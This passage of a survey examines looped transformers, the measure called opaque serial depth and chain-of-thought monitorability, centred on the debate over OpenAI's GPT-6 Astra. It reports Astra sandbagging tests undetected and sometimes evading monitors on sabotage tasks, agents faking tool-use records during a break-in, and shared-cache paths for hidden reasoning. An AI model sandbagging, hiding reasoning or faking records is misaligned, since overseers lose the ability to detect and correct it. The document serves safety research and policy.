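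Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a step-by-step chain in Huginn, but they decoded its states with lenses and trained no probes. In Sesodia and colleagues' small models, the logit lens showed the walk in only one run per loop count, although probes often found it in the other runs. Huginn could therefore have a chain that the lenses missed. It may also have no chain, since it was trained on ordinary text with random loop counts.

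The letter-passing circuit in Ouro shows that loop-specific circuits can exist in a model with billions of parameters. But it comes from a single fine-tuned copy of the model. The experiment also identified the heads that carry the effect of an added map with 4.2 million parameters, and the released model may not use those heads the same way.

Fine-tuning can change how Ouro divides its work. Wu and colleagues trained two copies on a puzzle that repeatedly deletes the leftmost pair of neighbouring opposites, such as "hot cold", from a list of words. The copy trained on every loop's result made one deletion per loop. The copy trained only on the final answer got 255 of 256 questions right by loop 3, including questions about the fourth deletion. Both copies have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so a researcher who mapped one copy's loops would have been wrong about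 the other's.

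## Measuring how much reasoning can go unwritten

Researchers can't yet say in detail what a large looped model computes in its loops. They can more easily estimate how much it could compute there before outputting a token, because that depends mostly on the architecture.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that a standard transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning without writing any of it down. Suppose a task takes 100 steps in sequence, and a model with 32 layers can do one step per layer. After the top layer, the reasoning can continue from the bottom only through a token that the model writes. The 100 steps need four passes through the layers, so the reasoning has to go through at least three written tokens.

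The paper compares these tokens to working memory. It also argues that people can usually understand them, because models learn what words mean from human text and tend to keep those meanings when they reason. If both points hold, a model must write out part of its reasoning on any sufficiently hard task, and an overseer can read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites supporting research in which hard enough tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning.

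On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit, and further training could change that habit. Monitors have caught models misbehaving because their reasoning contained phrases such as "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* says it is unclear how many of these models needed to write such things and how many merely tended to. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, it may write only the parts that look harmless. Some dangerous actions may also take very little reasoning.

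### From layers to operations

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind (2026) quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. Counting layers would be an imprecise way to measure this length because it isn't obvious what a layer is. A normalisation step could count as its own layer or as part of another, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a single matrix multiplication.

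They count elementary operations instead, using the circuits that theorists use to study what transformers can compute. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. For a network $f$ with $S$ parameters,

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of $S$, and $P$ is any path through that circuit from an input to an output. Because we take the minimum over circuits, the result doesn't depend on how a programmer wrote the code. The size limit rules out enormous lookup tables, which could store the answer to every possible input in a fairly shallow circuit.

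Since a gate takes at most two numbers, adding up a long list takes several levels. Eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one, so the depth is $\log_2 8 = 3$. For $n$ numbers it is $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

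| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply the input by a weight, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply by weights, add four products, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply by weights, add four products | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Neurons in the same layer work in parallel, so widening the network increases its depth only because the sums take longer. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the depth would be 25.

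To measure *opaque* depth, we restart the count at each point that a person can read. If the small network ran twice, with the first output as the second input, the total depth would be 18, but the opaque depth would still be 9 if a person could read and understand the number passed between the runs. In a standard transformer, the readable points are the tokens, so opaque depth covers a single pass through the stack, however much text the model writes.

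### Bounds for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for the Gemma 3 models, a family of open-weight models from Google, at their maximum context lengths:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the layers attend only to the last 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to the whole context of 32,768 tokens and have a depth of 181. Together they come to

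$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 = 4{,}442$$

and the embedding, the final normalisation and the readout add 48. Doubling the context would add only 8, because it adds one level to each of two sums in four layers. The number of layers matters far more. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

### How depth grows with the text

Other architectures allow much longer unwritten computations. A computation can be pictured as a path through a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. In a standard transformer, every step goes up a row, and attention lets it move to a later column at the same time. A recurrent network can also carry a state sideways from token to token without going up. With continuous thoughts, which feed the final hidden state back in as the next input, a computation can go from the top row back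 to the bottom without passing through a word.

In the table below, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the hidden state, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_c$ the number of continuous thoughts. The last column gives the number of steps, counting each layer as one step, for a model with 32 layers and 1,000 tokens or thoughts.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Longest path in the example |
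|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 32 |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ | 1,032 |
| Continuous thoughts, if nobody can read them | $L\,T_c(\log T + \log D)$ | 32,000 |

When the text doubles to 2,000 tokens, the first path stays at 32, the second grows to 2,032, and the third grows to 64,000, provided the number of thoughts also doubles. If a model can also store hidden states in a lasting memory, read them later and write new ones, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the path length, because each stored state may result from a long chain of earlier ones.

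A looped transformer falls between the standard transformer and the model with continuous thoughts. If each loop attends only to the same loop at earlier tokens, looping the whole stack $r$ times multiplies the depth by about $r$, but the depth doesn't grow with the length of the text as it does with continuous thoughts.

### Redwood Research's version

In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own version of the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026). This version has a stricter standard for readability and a different kind of gate. Each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to $10^{26}$ gates. One gate can therefore multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply a ReLU, which would take three levels in the DeepMind version. A gate can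 also take four 16-bit numbers at once, packed in pairs. These and other savings lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden size $d$ and a context of $S$ tokens, Redwood gives the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

Nearly all of this comes from long sums. Each layer has three sums over the hidden size and one over the feed-forward network's inner layer, which is usually four times as wide, so its sum takes two more levels. Attention adds a sum over the tokens and a seven-level sum over the roughly 128 entries of a head. Everything else takes about eight levels, so the fixed levels add up to $2 + 7 + 8 = 17$.

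Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, its depth is about

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

If the model runs its whole stack twice for each token, the depth doubles to 10,320. That is as deep as an ordinary model with 120 separate layers of the same size, $120 \times 86 = 10{,}320$. Doubling the context of the original 60-layer model instead would add 60 to its depth, and doubling its hidden size would add 240.

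A second loop doubles a model's depth at once, while ordinary transformers would take about three to four years to double theirs. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If developers increase training compute fivefold each year and divide it between parameters and data in the usual way, depth grows by a factor of $5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$ a year. No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000.

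### Why a loop count is easier to raise

*Opaque serial depth* is the same for a model that runs 60 layers twice as for one that runs 120 layers once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a 2026 forum post about OpenAI's model, argues that there is no reason to worry more about the looped model. If anything, it might be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights restricts what the model can compute.

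But the looped model is easier to deepen afterwards. To double the ordinary model's depth, its developer has to train another 120 layers, and the deeper model is slower and more expensive to train. The looped model's developer can reach a depth of 20,640 by raising the loop count from two to four, perhaps with a little fine-tuning. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the post quotes, compares the loop count to a "dial". A developer could truthfully report a low depth for a model that can be run at a much higher one.

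Running more loops doesn't always help. Huginn could use 64 loops even though it rarely ran that many in training, but in other looped language models, improvement levelled off near the average loop count used in training. Running eight loops on a model trained with two would probably add much more depth than ability. The risk is greater with a model trained with many loops but run with few, because its developer has already trained it to use more. Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure, but they think the maximum depth at which the model could easily run and still perform well would also be informative.

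### A path through a shared cache

A cap on loops limits depth only if early loops can't read the results of later ones. When each loop has its own cache, loop 1 of a token reads only what earlier tokens stored on loop 1. Separate caches take a lot of memory, so some designs let several loops share a cache slot.

Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots, which it overwrites in rotation. Loops 1 and 6 use the same slot. While the model generates text, it finishes one token before it starts the next, so by the time token B begins, token A's loop 6 has overwritten what its loop 1 stored. On its first loop, B therefore reads a result that took A six loops to reach. B then runs its own loops 2 to 6 and leaves a still later result for token C:

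$$A_1 \to \cdots \to A_6 \to B_1 \to \cdots \to B_6 \to C_1 \to \cdots \to C_{10}$$

The jump from $A_6$ to $B_1$ happens partway through the block, so the two partial loops add up to one. The path through three tokens is then 20 loops long, although no token runs more than ten. Through $n$ tokens it is

$$10 + 5(n-1)$$

loops long, or 505 loops for 100 tokens. If the model had only one slot, loop 1 would read the result of loop 10, and the path would be $10 + 9 \times 99 = 901$ loops long.

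If the 60-layer stack from the earlier example were the shared block, ten loops would seem to cap the depth at 51,600. In the five-slot design, a path through 1,000 tokens would be about 26 million deep. Sheffield and colleagues say that depth in such designs grows linearly with the number of tokens.

The model still has to produce tokens to extend this path, but their content doesn't matter. Even a row of dots would add five loops per dot to a chain of steps that never passes through a readable word, whereas dots can't lengthen the chain in a standard transformer.

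Whether this path exists depends on the cache design. Overwriting slots creates it, and so does keeping only the last loop's entries, which Ouro's developers suggested for generating answers. Storing only the first loop's entries doesn't create it, because no loop can then read a later loop's results. Copying a token's last state forward after it stops early doesn't create it either.

Geiping and colleagues noted this effect when they described cache sharing in Huginn. With 32 loops and four slots, a token's loop 1 reads the result of the previous token's loop 29, so a path through 100 tokens could be 2,804 loops long. Huginn probably makes little use of such paths. It couldn't learn to reason along them in ordinary parallel training, where they don't exist, and it has only a short memory of earlier loops. A model trained on text it generated itself, with the shared cache in place, might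 learn to use them.

### One model, several bounds

These depths are all upper bounds. Researchers measure the depth of a circuit that computes the same function as the model, but nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest such circuit. For Gemma 3 1B, the hand calculation gives 4,490, DeepMind's automatic calculator gives 5,728, and Redwood's version gives 1,954.

The bound is an upper limit on what a model can do, so a high value isn't evidence that the model reasons at length. Huginn's failed second training run, for example, gained nothing from its extra loops. Also, most of the levels in these calculations are spent adding up long lists of numbers, so a depth of 5,160 doesn't mean 5,160 steps of reasoning.

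Some of the depth may have nothing to do with reasoning. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs two iterative normalisations in each of its 61 layers, and each normalisation adds about 100 levels. Together they add about 12,200 levels, though each works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

Loose bounds can still be used to compare models if the same method produced them. The automatic calculator's bounds are 27–29% higher than the hand-calculated ones for all four Gemma models, so it would rank the models in the same order. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both and putting similar effort into tightening each bound.

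### Is the limit low enough?

Even an exact figure might not be reassuring. The same forum post quotes Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who asked experts in circuit complexity what a limit on depth implies. They told him that the limit has to be very low to rule out much. He calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". The post assumes that he means layers, since existing models already have far more than a few hundred operations in sequence.

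The theory of looped transformers gives this view some support, since some constructions solve a thousand-step problem in fewer than a hundred layer applications. But trained models fall well short of these constructions, so Irving's objection is stronger against using depth as a guarantee than against using it to compare architectures. The difference between a depth of 5,160 and one in the millions is informative even if 5,160 is not a safe level.

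Choosing a threshold is also hard because people count operations differently. According to the post, Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed treating a model as relying mainly on text if no more than 100,000 sequential operations bypass readable words. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, which would allow 250 loops. But GPT-3 has 96 layers, a hidden size of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens, so Redwood's formula gives a depth of about 8,000. On that count, the same threshold would allow only 12 loops.

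Tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning may be a better guide to how much depth is dangerous. The post cites a study its author worked on, which estimated the longest tasks models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of task length. If the relationship held, a model with twice as many layers could handle tasks about six times as long. The post describes the figure as uncertain and predicts that extra loops would help less than extra layers. It also cites a rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors.

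A model may not need to plan a whole attack in its hidden states. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and some faked the records of their tool use. This convinced the post's author that evading oversight takes less hidden reasoning than expected, because a model that can fake those records could use them to hide further reasoning. The author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth isn't enough to plan such evasion reliably, but that ten or twenty times might be.

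Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. If many agents exchanged hidden states instead of messages, they could together do far more unreadable computation than one agent could, even if the longest chain of steps did not grow. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also tracking the total computation that a group of models can do without readable text in between.

### Who decides what counts as readable

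The choice of readable points can change the result more than anything else in the calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to choose them. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they see at a given point. The other is to ask what training optimised the content at that point for. Content trained to imitate human text or to look good to people should be understandable, unless stronger incentives pushed it in another direction.

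Sheffield and colleagues build on the second approach. For a point to count as readable, the model must have learned from human-understandable material, such as text or code, to produce its output there. The output must stay within the vocabulary that the model learned from that material. And the developers must not have modified the model to treat the output as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its hidden states. The two groups disagree about some intermediate steps:

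| Intermediate step | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought after reinforcement learning | Probably readable for now | Readable, even if it becomes garbled |
| Drafts from a model that revises whole texts and passes on only tokens | Readable | Readable |
| Weighted mixtures of several tokens | Readable | Not readable |
| Continuous thoughts | Depends on how they were trained | Not readable |

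By Redwood's formula, the 60-layer model reasoning through 1,000 token mixtures would have an opaque serial depth of 5,160 if the mixtures counted as readable and about 5.2 million if they didn't.

Better interpretability tools could make more points readable. If people could reliably understand the hidden state at the end of each loop, the 60-layer model looped twice would again have a depth of about 5,160. Current tools can't do this reliably, even at the ends of Ouro's loops, where its states are easiest to decode. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a readable state is only a snapshot. If one draft of a text says the answer is 8 and the next says 7, a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why.

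Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count a garbled chain of thought as readable so that developers can calculate depth before training, when nobody knows how legible the text will be. They also worry that a legibility requirement would encourage developers to train models to write clean English, which could make the text a less faithful record of the reasoning. After training, developers can check the text by paraphrasing it and seeing whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the model may have been relying on something in the wording that people can't see, although unfamiliar phrasing can also lower performance. A model can have a low opaque serial depth and still write reasoning that nobody can follow, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

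## GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

Researchers can bound the opaque serial depth of an open model such as Gemma 3 from its published architecture. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, the early debate relied on one news report, a few short statements from OpenAI staff and outsiders' tests of the finished model.

### The report and the reply

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. (Gizmodo dates the report to the same day as OpenAI's post on Astra's monitoring, *Path to Astra*, which was published on 1 September.) According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the method to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

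A few hours later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph is the network of operations that turns a model's input into its output, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations.

Pachocki's statement puts an upper limit on Astra's depth but doesn't reveal its design. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, but suppose it was 100. Astra could then apply up to 200 layers to each token, and it could reach 200 with 200 separate layers, 100 layers looped twice or 50 looped four times. The statement doesn't support the forum post's guess of three or four loops over any other number. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that OpenAI had not officially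 confirmed it and that the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

Other OpenAI researchers came closer to a denial. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at full scale would be one of the darkest in AI so far, and that it had not come. Micah Carroll said it was false that OpenAI was using "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read. These statements could both be true of a model that loops two or three times, if Korbak and Carroll use "recurrent" and "neuralese" only for much longer unwritten computations. Kahn (2026), however, treats looping as established in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*. He reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped architecture. That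 would confirm looping, but the words he quotes from Pachocki don't mention it. He also reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

Pachocki's figure is also ambiguous. It may describe the depth of computation for one token or the longest chain of computation in a whole response that doesn't pass through written tokens. These are the same length in a standard transformer, but if a looped model shares its cache between loops, the chain can grow with every token. Twice GPT-4's depth would then be an accurate per-token figure but a poor measure of how long the model can reason without writing its reasoning down. No public evidence shows that Astra shares its cache in this way.

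### Why the report caused alarm

Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which recommends preserving monitorability, a property that loops could weaken. Before Pachocki replied, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators had worked out what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face largely by reading the agents' chains of thought.

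According to Kahn, several experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he was worried about a gradual move towards many loops.

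Kahn overstates the technique's effect when he writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Looped language models can still write out their reasoning, as Huginn and Ouro do, and OpenAI's monitoring of Astra depends on its chain of thought. Raschka adds in a separate note that a repeated layer does the same kind of unwritten work as any other layer.

### OpenAI's findings on monitorability

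The system card, the technical report that OpenAI (2026) published with Astra and revised during September, describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The Stack reports that this holds even for a monitor that sees Astra's tool calls and outputs as well as its reasoning.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on tests without getting caught, it succeeded, and on some sabotage tasks it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. The system card also reports that, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol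 and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Most of the findings on evasion come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In its alignment tests, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These results are encouraging, but if the monitors rely on the chain of thought, a less informative chain would lower the number of flags even if Astra misbehaved just as often.

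OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text. It concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. However, models differ in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. If Astra can do much more in its hidden states than Sol could, it may be capable of more serious misbehaviour without written reasoning.

### Tests without written reasoning

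Several groups have measured how much Astra can do when it has to answer immediately. They can't see its hidden states, so they rely on the reasoning token count reported by OpenAI's interface, which was zero in the three tests below.

LatentMathBench, which one person published in a forum post, measures the number of sequential steps most directly. It generates lists of small calculations such as "b = b − d" and "a = b + 2". Each line changes one of up to four variables, and later lines use the new values. The model gives the final value of one variable as a single number. The score is the number of steps at which the model is right half the time. Astra's score was about four times that of Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times GPT-4's.

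The author later found that some of this lead could come from shortcuts. On long lists with only one variable, Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because some results become more likely than others; multiplying by an even number, for example, always gives an even number. The author therefore added one version that only swaps values and another that uses addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR. Every model scored lower on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

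Three times as many steps doesn't require three times the depth. A model that combines swaps in pairs can handle twice as many with each extra round, and the ordinary transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained needed about 4.8 more layers per doubling. At that rate, tripling the number of swaps would take

$$4.8 \times \log_2 3 \approx 7.6$$

extra layers. Those were small models trained for one task, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to Astra. But it shows that the result is compatible with Pachocki's statement. The author built the test to look for an unwritten path through a shared cache, and a high score can't distinguish such a path from a better use of ordinary layers. The safer conclusion, which the author also draws, is that the depth of the computation graph is a poor guide to how many steps a model can do unwritten.

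LatentMathBench is also a single person's work on artificial problems, and the comparison covers only OpenAI models, because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. It reuses 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, an earlier study of the longest tasks that models can do without a chain of thought, measured by how long the tasks take a person. These are some of the percentages of correct answers:

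| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Turning these scores into a time horizon is harder, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the suite has few long tasks. The usual calculation gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which cut the estimate to about 19 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone,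 but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to 62 minutes, which covers the whole range the researchers give for Astra. Astra's median horizon was only two to three minutes on the benchmarks where one could still be measured, but this leaves out everything it had mastered. The two models also received slightly different instructions.

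The same researchers added meaningless counting tokens to the prompt. On competition mathematics, 100 of them raised Astra's score by 9.5 percentage points, 500 by 12.4 and 1,000 by 11.6. One might expect the gains to continue if Astra used a path through a shared cache that grew with each token, so their levelling off is weak evidence against such a path. Filler also helps ordinary transformers with work they can do in parallel, and the benchmark that most resembles a serial chain could not show a gain because Astra already scored 100% on it.

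### One more lookup at a time

Subramani wrote 24 questions himself, which makes it unlikely that Astra had met them in training, and asked each one at least 20 times. One family of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named. The versions differ in how they identify the city:

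| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as questions require more lookups, though the gap between 70% and 62% is too small to mean much with 50 samples each. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol's at two or three. He points out that a person who knew the facts could answer all of these questions within two minutes, so a horizon of 30 minutes doesn't mean Astra can do any half-hour task in its hidden states.

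He leans towards looping as the cause, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Kohli and colleagues' matched-compute experiments support that mechanism, since only the looped models learned to combine facts. If Astra works this way, a second loop could improve its ability to chain facts by more than the added depth suggests. But Ouro-1.4B did poorly on three-hop questions despite its four loops, so looping alone isn't enough. We also don't know that Sol is unlooped, since Pachocki referred to OpenAI's "present frontier models" without saying how they differ.

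### Looping or general ability

OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor because it is more capable. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), published five days after the report, gives three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes private reasoning harder to separate from supervised output. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. And with better pretraining, they can do more without writing anything down. The essay doesn't mention recurrent depth, and Pachocki had said in his earlier reply that the decline had "reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

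OpenAI had grounds to expect some decline in monitorability from scale alone. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained models that differed a hundredfold in pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. In general, a smaller model that wrote more was easier to monitor than a larger one that wrote less. The researchers attribute this to the larger model's greater computation per token, which lets it do more of its reasoning in hidden states. They trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

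Raschka reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two earlier models. GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than its larger counterpart, Sol, for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol that much less interpretable. A better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. He notes that the system card mostly links Astra's lower monitorability to shorter, less informative reasoning, and he sees no evidence that looping is the root cause.

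Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation, however. The system card reports that Astra has lower full-context monitorability than Sol "across most output token lengths", so it is harder to monitor even when the two models write about the same amount. Each token Astra writes reveals less. We would expect this if Astra did more computation per token, but both a larger model and a looped one would do that.

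Training also seems to have contributed to Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Korbak reports that this control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. In December 2025, OpenAI had also found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the two large training runs it examined. Looping may contribute indirectly, since Korbak says that control has risen together with unwritten reasoning ability over several generations of models. But looping doesn't obviously explain why control increased during Astra's training when it hadn't during that of earlier models.

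Subramani objects that "more intelligent" isn't an explanation, since some specific mechanism must let Astra do more steps without writing them down. The objection is fair, and it shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Looping is one way to make a model more capable without making it write more, so Pachocki's third cause could include it. The clearest test would be to train two versions of a model on the same data with the same depth, one looped and one with separate layers, and compare how well monitors can read them. A third, shallower version would show how much harder the extra depth itself makes the model to monitor. Only a company that trains models of this size could run that test at the relevant scale.

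### Turning up the loop count

Even if Astra's loops did little harm, OpenAI might be able to add more. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who compared the loop count to a dial, asked OpenAI whether it could easily run Astra at a much greater depth and get correspondingly better performance, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. He also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without its reasoning being read, or to get past a monitor, is a jump above the earlier trend, and whether the new architecture makes a much greater depth a natural choice for a future training run.

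The tests partly answer the second question. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that the unwritten time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimates for Astra are already about 30 minutes. Unless they are badly inflated, Astra is well above the trend, whatever the cause.

The answer to the first question depends on how many loops OpenAI used in training, which it hasn't disclosed. Greenblatt's worry is justified if OpenAI trained Astra with many loops and limits the number when people use the model.

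On the third, published research gives companies a reason to loop a few times, but not yet many times. Raschka describes *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper on mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings. *SMELT* runs the middle half of the layers twice, makes the model narrower to offset the extra computation, and adds experts to restore the number of parameters. *SMELT* estimates that this design reaches the same loss with 6.8–18% less training compute. That is a better result for looping than the scaling law of Schwethelm and colleagues would suggest, though the design changes more than the loop count. Like most recent open models, *SMELT* uses only two passes, and nobody outside the large companies has shown whether ten or a hundred would be worth the extra computation at Astra's size.

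### Disclosing depth

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026) asks companies to routinely answer questions like these. It has three parts.

First, companies would report the approximate opaque serial depth of their strongest models, and outside inspectors would verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Inspectors could interview employees instead of examining the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false claims to them. Ideally, companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange hidden states or share parts of a cache. Instead of depth, or alongside it, they could track how fast a model's abilities without written reasoning grow compared with its overall abilities.

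Second, companies would publish their evidence on monitorability, and independent experts would review the full results and run their own tests, for example every six months. Third, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

Pachocki's statement is a rough version of the first part. He gave depth as a multiple of another model's, as Redwood also recommends, but that model was GPT-4, whose depth is secret, and he gave no counting method or outside check. Outsiders would learn much more from a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way for both, and it would not reveal how many loops Astra runs. It might not answer Greenblatt's first question, though, because Redwood asks for the greatest depth among models in substantial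 use, and a model that runs two loops but could run 20 would be counted at its two-loop depth.

OpenAI had already made a looser commitment in the system card, where it promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it doesn't specify, without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises. Pachocki's essay calls for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and Korbak wants the leading companies to jointly commit not to build models that can't be monitored.

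Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued after the news report that publishing the technical methods behind a leading model helps others copy its abilities, so the public benefit has to be extraordinary. Redwood accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property, but considers the public interest strong enough to justify it. It chose a single number for depth partly because that reveals far less than a description of the architecture.
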